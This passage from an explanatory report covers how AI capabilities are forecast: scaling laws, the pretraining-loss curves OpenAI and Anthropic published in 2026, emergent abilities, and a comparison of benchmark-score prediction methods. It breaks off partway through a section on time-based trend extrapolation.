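The value of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this kind of forecast for language models. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters on web text and found that loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of text and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was 0.050 with the best model size at each budget. They fitted the curve without a floor on the loss, although they wrote that it must flatten eventually. They also noticed that at roughly a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula would begin to predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed for the text that such a run would use.

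Developers took practical advice from the paper as well. With ten times the compute, it recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They split the reducible part of the loss in two, with *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens:

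*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99, so 0.25 of its 0.30 reducible loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94 when the terms are added before rounding. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Gopher scored 60%, so a difference in predicted loss of 0.06 before rounding can accompany a clear difference in ability.

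Kaplan's group had fitted a smooth curve to models trained in a way that wasted compute at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed this on how the earlier experiments had lowered the learning rate during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes. The 2020 paper had left the last layer out of its compute count, used too long a warm-up phase for small models, and not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. All of these distort small runs more than large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line. The 2022 formula also had errors, and when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the estimated loss floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82.

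A scaling law forecasts the results of one training recipe. Another recipe might do better with the same compute, and developers are always looking for better ones.

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), the company fitted the three-number curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which was not in the training data. With *b* = 0.05, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute would cut the reducible part of the loss by 37%, so this was a long extrapolation. But the report doesn't give the compute or the fitted numbers, and companies have more reason to publish successful forecasts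 than failed ones.

### OpenAI's curve bends in 2026

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, to support a proposal for common limits on development. The test text again came from OpenAI's codebase and was the same for every model. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

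Most of the fall is recent. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the released models against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The multiple depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

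None of this tests the scaling law, because the chart shows loss against time. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, but also when a better recipe gets more out of the same compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one. Even a rough conversion from loss to compute is very uncertain. If *b* were 0.05 and the floor were zero, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would be equivalent to using about 29 times as much compute. If the floor were 0.4, it would be equivalent to using about 700 times as much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself names the unknown floor as one of four weaknesses of the measure.

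The break could be partly an artefact of measurement. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Another possible cause is OpenAI's move from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they should, and the trend before 2026 looks too flat. But one switch in 2024 could not produce a steep fall two years later. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the shape is an artefact but does not rule it out.

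The choice of test text could matter too. It is all code, so a model trained on more code would probably predict it better without necessarily predicting other kinds of text any better. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may improve pretraining.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. By this account the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to the date of the bend. OpenAI could then apply its backlog of improvements, together with computing capacity it had not yet used for pretraining, in a few quick increases of scale. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the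 null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR reportedly thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A backlog at OpenAI explains the flat stretch and the size of the bend, but it would not explain a speed-up at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration may be common to both companies.

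The two readings lead to very different forecasts. Catching up ends when the backlog is used up, but Pachocki thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to it. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. A drop of 0.07, from 0.76 to the middle of that range, would take a little over five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Because there is less than a year of data since the bend, a forecaster should give both rates some weight.

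### Why the companies' losses cannot be compared

Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves show when each company sped up, but they cannot show which company has the better pretrained model. One reason is that, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token.

Suppose company A splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while company B splits it into 320 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 per token. A predicted the passage slightly better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 250 × 0.80 = 200 and B's is 320 × 0.65 = 208. Dividing each total by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens makes the losses comparable, giving 0.200 for A and 0.208 for B. Several OpenAI employees responded to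 the objection by saying that this sort of adjustment is not hard.

Losses are hard to compare across companies because each company measures loss on its own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so the same model could have quite different losses on two companies' code. A shared test set would solve this only as long as it stayed out of everyone's training data. For now, only the slopes of the curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's post. Even that comparison is rough, since a slope also depends on the tokens and on how much of the test text is predictable at all. The date when a curve bends is safer to compare than the size of the bend.

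### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's post came from Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. To show how much that matters, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage gives these figures:

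| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. The loss hardly changes between GPT-4o and o3, but the index rises by 22 points. If AECI has the same scale as the ECI, Epoch AI's curve for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI converts the two models' index values to scores of 2% and 68%. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining but not that reasoning training. Its loss is clearly lower than o3's, but its index value is 12 points lower. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

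The table also contains some evidence in favour of loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher index. Loss seems to rank models sensibly when their post-training is similar. That fits Raschka's description, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge. But two models are weak evidence for a rule, and a forecaster outside the company usually cannot tell how similar two models' post-training was.

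The record over time agrees with the table. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as for other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI was mainly OpenAI's, while Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. OpenAI's ECI therefore began to rise faster midway through the period in which its pretraining loss barely moved, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed the change.

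In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. If a lower loss reflects greater intelligence, at least in part, one would expect some sign of it in the indices. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December, as Techkoll reports. They think that models differ in a second respect, which is how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes good use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model is no better at predicting text. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both factors, whereas loss reflects only one. (OpenAI found that a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news.)

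On this hypothesis, OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of tokens and its 2026 gains more from pretraining, and the two combined could have grown without a break. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. Scoring all the models with the same small limit on output tokens could test it. If the hypothesis is right, results under that limit should follow the loss more closely and show some sign of the 2026 break.

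A developer with a settled recipe can therefore forecast the loss of its next pretrained model well, and use that to estimate roughly how strong a starting point the model will be for post-training. It needs a separate forecast of the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Neither forecast can be used to tell which abilities will appear. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim he admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. In a comment on the same chart, reprinted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

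## Predicting task scores from compute and from earlier models

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do, so researchers also fit curves to the task scores of smaller or earlier models. Some of these curves have predicted larger models' scores to within a few percentage points, and others have been badly wrong. One reason is that a score can rise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

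### How steady progress can produce a jump

Suppose a model has to write a 50-token answer, and the scoring program gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.90, its chance of a correct answer is 0.90^50, or 0.5%. If the probability per token is 0.99, the chance is 60%.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance that all 50 are right |
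|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 60% |

The values in the first two columns change gradually. Giving credit for each correct token would show a rise from 90% to 99%, while all-or-nothing scoring makes a useless model appear to become a fairly good one. A small benchmark makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 such questions, a model with a 0.5% chance of answering each correctly gets none right about 60% of the time, which gives it the same score as a model with no ability at all.

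### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of jumps in real scores. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23, so one family's threshold would not have given the other's.

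Flat scores can also mislead people about why a model fails. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the training compute and none of the changes they had suggested.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergent abilities may be a mirage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score makes smooth improvement look like a sudden jump, whereas a continuous score would show the improvement all along. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces one of their charts, in which the jump disappears when the score is continuous.

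Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models that scored near chance, which is consistent with the explanation. But scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick one option. The falling loss also did not indicate at what scale the score would start to rise sharply.

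Later experiments found breaks on continuous scores too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested models at many points during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. It replaced accuracy with two continuous scores: the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Like accuracy, both improved markedly only after the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level.

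*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to add numbers that differ only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. When the models had to add longer numbers, their results fell into two separate clusters, even on a continuous score. For such a task, a forecaster should give the probability that the next run lands in the better cluster, because the average score would not be typical of either cluster.

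The two sides are probably right about different tasks. A smoother score also helps a forecaster little unless she can convert it back into the score that matters to users. Someone who orders a program needs all of it to work, so for them the jump from 0.5% to 60% is a real improvement, whatever its cause.

### Wrong options spoil multiple-choice forecasts

Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict, even though the model doesn't have to get a long chain of tokens right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to how the model divides probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets the whole 0.6. A forecaster therefore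 has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the correct one.

More compute can make an answer worse. In an invented example, a small model answers a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia. It gives Canberra a probability of 2% and Sydney 1%, and spreads the rest over words that are not among the options. A larger model has learned to favor big Australian cities and the actual capital, so it gives Canberra 20% and Sydney 30%. The larger model gets the question wrong because it ranks Sydney first, even though it gives the correct answer ten times the probability that the small model did.

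Schaeffer and colleagues examined five model families on twelve benchmarks, question by question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the other listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered the share further. The Brier score did not restore the correlation even though it is continuous, so using a continuous metric, the remedy in Schaeffer's 2023 paper, does not work here.

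Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift of probability between two wrong options can change an answer without an opposite shift elsewhere. A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each wrong option separately. These probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the right option, but for a given probability on the right option, they vary by several orders of magnitude.

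### From compute to loss to score

The two-step method uses loss as a stepping stone. The developer trains a series of small models and fits a curve that predicts loss from compute, usually the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. A second curve, fitted to the same models, converts loss *L* into a score:

score = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *b* is the lowest score, *a* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, *L*₀ is the loss at the midpoint and *k* is the steepness. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3.

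Wherever the S-curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss produces a larger error in the predicted score. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *k* = 10 and *L*₀ = 0.80, a predicted loss of 0.80 gives a score of 50%. If the real loss is 0.82, the score is 45%, so a relative error of 2.5% in the loss leads to a relative error of 10% in the score.

The second curve also depends on the models' training text and on the text used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models seemed clearly better at equal loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure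 loss reversed which collection looked better. A developer who changes the training mix between the small runs and the large one therefore can't assume that the old curve still holds.

### Straight from compute to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the middle step. If *Q* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *C* is its training compute, their law is

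−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

with *A* and *α* fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

The 50-token example gives some idea of why such a law might work. The negative logarithm of the chance of a fully correct answer is 50 times the loss per token, so if that loss falls toward zero as a power of compute, the score follows this law exactly. But real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and Krajewski and colleagues present the law as an empirical fit without explaining why it holds.

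Suppose one model scores 20% on a benchmark and another, trained with ten times the compute, scores 40%. If *Q* is the score, −ln *Q* falls from 1.609 to 0.916, which is a factor of 0.569. If each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor, the next two scores will be 59% and 74%. A straight line in log-odds through the same two scores predicts 64% and 83%. Two scores are not enough to tell which curve is right, and the predictions differ more after the second increase than after the first.

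Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the law to runs that used 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations, leaving out scores less than five points above chance, and then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. It ranged from half a point on SciQ, which contains science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

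They also compared the direct law with the two-step method on the same runs. The direct law was off by an average of 1.5 points (a relative error of 2.0%), and the two-step versions were off by 4.4 points (6.7%) and 4.7 points (6.4%). The direct law's 2.0% is well below the 4.7% in the paper's benchmark-by-benchmark results, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact error sizes.

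For models trained on different amounts of text per parameter, one version of the law replaces the right-hand side with *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Its predictions of the held-out scores were off by an average of 1.8 points. Another version predicts how often at least one of *k* attempts at a programming problem succeeds, which makes it one of the few formulas that cover both training and inference compute. When fitted only to the smaller runs and at most 32 attempts, it was off by 2.8 points on the remaining results from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

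Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI extrapolated much further beyond its data. Krajewski and colleagues recount that the company fitted a power law to the logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, using models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In this single forecast on one benchmark, the average followed the trend, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

All 130 of Krajewski's models used one fixed recipe and had no post-training. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on code and mathematics, and scored more than ten points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks. The law fitted those eight well, so it describes how a score grows once the training data support the skill and the models have begun to acquire it.

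### Learning from public models

Few people outside the large companies can train 130 models, but anyone can look up the scores of models that others have trained. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced observational scaling, which uses these scores in place of new training runs. They took a set of standard benchmarks that many public models had completed and reduced the scores to a few common factors, each a weighted sum of the benchmarks. For a new task, they fit

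log-odds of the score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + *w*₃*F*₃

where the *F*s are a model's factor values and the *w*s are weights for that task. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, the second of these factors emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. The method resembles the capability index of Ho and colleagues, but it lets a model be good at code and mediocre elsewhere.

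Forecasting from compute also requires knowing how the factors grow with it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted three factors that accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores in their own data. Only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. A forecaster who knows the next model's compute can therefore say something about its general level of ability, but rather little about its relative strengths.

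Zhang and colleagues' main question is what a developer can reasonably hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute once post-training is done. Models with the same compute differ widely, so they estimate the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below:

boundary = *y*₀ + *H* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *β* log₁₀ *C*)))

*y*₀ is the floor, *H* is the height of the curve above it, and *a* and *β* set its position and steepness. The data are the scores of about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks, and nearly all come from models whose parameters anyone can download. At 10^24 pretraining operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 56% on MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and 54% on MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems).

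Zhang and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next three months. At each level of compute, 98% of the new models should have scored below the boundary, and the actual share was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The paper's "calibration error" measures this error in the share of models below the boundary, not the error in predicted scores. The test is lenient because a boundary of 100% on every benchmark, which no model can exceed, would be off by only two points.

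A boundary that ignores compute was off by 3.6 points. The more informative comparison uses a penalty that also grows with the distance between the boundary and the scores. By that measure, the compute-based curve did about 21% better than the constant boundary on later models. Compute clearly helps, but less than the headline figure suggests. The test used only levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so it shows that the curves hold for a few months but not whether they extend to larger models.

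On four of the six benchmarks the boundary hardly moved from one period to the next, but on mathematics it kept rising. For models of 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers may also have trained later models of that size on more text, so better post-training may not explain the whole rise. Pretrained models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A forecast from pretraining compute should therefore stay accurate longest for tests of knowledge and become outdated fastest where post-training methods are improving.

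### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the right steps when it sees them. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to get a signal from models that all score near zero. They feed an expert's written solution through the model and record, at each token, how well the model anticipated what the expert wrote next. The proxy metric is a weighted average over the solution:

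proxy = Σ *w*ₜ*m*ₜ / Σ *w*ₜ

Here *m*ₜ is a statistic for token *t*, for instance 1 if the expert's token was among the model's five most likely and 0 if it wasn't. The weight *w*ₜ might be larger for rare tokens, or for tokens the model was unsure about. Combining ten statistics with eight weightings gives 80 proxies. The whole set takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. The expert can be a person or a stronger model.

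The researchers used the proxies to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks that they had not used to choose the weights. The rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. They also used proxies to choose among 25 collections of training text. With the best proxy, they picked the better of two collections more than 85% of the time, using tiny models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Matching that accuracy by comparing small models' benchmark scores would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute.

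Patel and colleagues tested forecasting on a single training run, that of the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves linking accuracy to a proxy, to loss or to compute over the first 80,000 training steps, then used them to predict the final model's accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Across ten benchmarks, the proxy curves were off by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute.

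Results varied across the ten benchmarks behind this average, and the proxy was the best predictor on only five. On HellaSwag, the proxy-based prediction was off by 0.3 points and the loss-based prediction by 9.4, but on the easier half of ARC, the errors were 4.9 points for the proxy and 0.1 for loss. The ten benchmarks are fairly simple multiple-choice tests, so the experiment doesn't show that proxies can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tasks. In a separate test on the harder benchmarks, the researchers extrapolated the proxy values, not accuracy, to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range.

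### Filling in missing scores

Developers test each new model on dozens of benchmarks, but rarely on the same ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the possible pairs, and built a program called BenchPress to estimate the rest. It converts percentages to log-odds and puts every benchmark on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale,

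predicted score = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The *u*s describe the model, the *v*s describe the benchmark, and the program fits both to the known scores. Suppose a model is usually one standard deviation above average, and the last two terms lower that by 0.3 for a benchmark on which its type of model does poorly. The model is then predicted to score 0.7 standard deviations above average. If the benchmark's average is 50% and its standard deviation is 1 in log-odds, the predicted score is 67%.

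Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one or three. The first tracks general ability. The second separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and search tasks, and doesn't rank models by strength. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. Part of that error comes from noise in the published scores, since different testing software can shift a score on the same benchmark by more than five points.

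GPT-5.5 did about as well, with a median error of 4.7 points, when the researchers gave it the scores of five similar models and hid all the names. When the names were visible, its error fell to 3.5 points. It could then use information from its training data about the models and benchmarks, possibly including the scores themselves.

The test closest to forecasting involved 27 models, with each model's scores predicted using only its known scores and those of models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the method's error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If ten of a model's 25 published scores are known, two fifths of the errors are automatically zero, so the median is a poor measure of the error on the other fifteen.

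BenchPress needs at least one score from a model, so it cannot by itself predict scores for a model that doesn't exist yet. It is most useful just after training, when a developer has run a few cheap tests and wants to predict the results of expensive ones. A forecaster could also predict a few scores by another method and use BenchPress to predict the rest, but the errors would accumulate as in the two-step method.

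### Tasks that follow no scaling law

Lourie and colleagues studied how often benchmark scores follow a simple law. They checked an earlier study's results on 46 tasks for a smooth relationship between loss and score that a forecaster could extrapolate. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, had one. On the others, the score jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as the models improved.

Researchers call the last pattern inverse scaling, and it can reverse. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task where the model judges whether a bet was wise when somebody made it, regardless of how it turned out. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better than all of them. One possible explanation is that a small model guesses, a medium one associates good outcomes with good decisions, and a large one understands the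 question. A forecaster who had only the earlier models' scores would have predicted a further decline.

Whether a task's scores appear to follow a trend can depend on the details of the study. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left out another task after finding that the testing software had contained a wrong answer key.

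Some of the irregularity may come from how the experiments were run. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law for loss, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Most researchers try far fewer than 256. The experiment measured loss, so it doesn't show how many of the 28 irregular tasks would become regular with better tuning. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit added up when the team extrapolated.

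The 39% figure is compatible with the success of Krajewski and colleagues, who used popular benchmarks and one well-tuned training recipe, and excluded scores close to chance. Lourie and colleagues counted every task, including those that the models had barely begun to learn. A forecaster who picks a new task before seeing any results is in a position closer to that of Lourie and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks, so forecasting the average is safer than forecasting the score on any one test.

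### Which method for which data

The choice of method depends mostly on what the forecaster has. The table gives errors in percentage points. Only the errors in the first two rows can be used to rank methods against each other, because the others come from different benchmarks.

| Available data | Method | How far the tests went | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs with the planned recipe | Direct law | 6.7 times the fitted compute | 1.5 to 2.0 |
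| The same runs and their loss on the answers | Two-step prediction | 6.7 times the fitted compute | about 4.5 |
| Early checkpoints of one run and expert solutions | Proxy metric | 18 times the fitted steps, in one 7-billion-parameter run | 2.4 |
| Compute and scores of many public models | Prescriptive boundary | The next three months, within the fitted range of compute | 2.2 (share of models, not score) |
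| Five scores of a new model and many of older ones | BenchPress | 27 models newer than the data | 4.8 (median, known scores included) |

A developer with its own small runs should start with the direct law and use the two-step method as a check, since a large disagreement suggests that one of the curves is wrong. The small runs should use the same data mix as the large one, and several should score at least five points above chance. Before forecasting, the developer can hold out its largest finished run and predict that run's score from the others. If the prediction fails, the task is probably one of the irregular ones, and a curve fitted to all the runs won't be any more reliable.

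How far a forecast extrapolates matters as much as the method. A developer who has done small runs of up to 10^23 operations and plans one of 10^25 has to extrapolate a hundredfold, about 15 times further than the direct law's published test. OpenAI extrapolated a thousandfold in a successful forecast for GPT-4, but one success doesn't justify a narrow error range. Neither the direct law nor a forecast of loss includes the gains from post-training. The mathematics boundary has risen rapidly, which suggests that old estimates of those gains will be too low.

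Someone outside the company usually has only public scores and a rough guess at the next model's compute. The prescriptive boundary gives a plausible upper range for open models similar to those in the data, and BenchPress can refine the forecast once the first scores appear. If every model so far scores at chance on a task, there is no curve to fit. The forecaster can still check whether newer models assign more probability to an expert's solution, but an increase shows only that they are getting closer to solving the task. The compute at which the score will start to rise remains very uncertain.

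## Extending trends in time

Forecasters outside the large AI companies seldom know how much compute the next model will use, and almost never know how its developer will train it, but release dates are public. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) based their forecasts on release dates because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. The forecaster plots the best result so far against the date, fits a line and reads off its value at a later date.

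### What has to continue

Models improve over time because companies buy more chips and researchers find better ways to use them. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that both will continue at the pace that produced it. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year.

Revenue covers a growing part of that cost. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth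 rate changes. For example, if one firm earns 9 and grows fourfold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.6-fold in the first year, 5.3-fold in the second and 6.5-fold in the third. A chart of the best model from any company can steepen in a similar way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

The forecaster also assumes that discoveries as useful as past ones will continue at about the same rate, and that companies will keep releasing models about as promptly. A company that held back its strongest model for six months would flatten the public trend even if its progress had not slowed.

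### Doubling times and the end of 2026

Time horizons have followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast needs only a starting value and a doubling time *T*:

horizon after *m* months = starting horizon × 2^(*m*/*T*)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The end of 2026 is thirteen months later.

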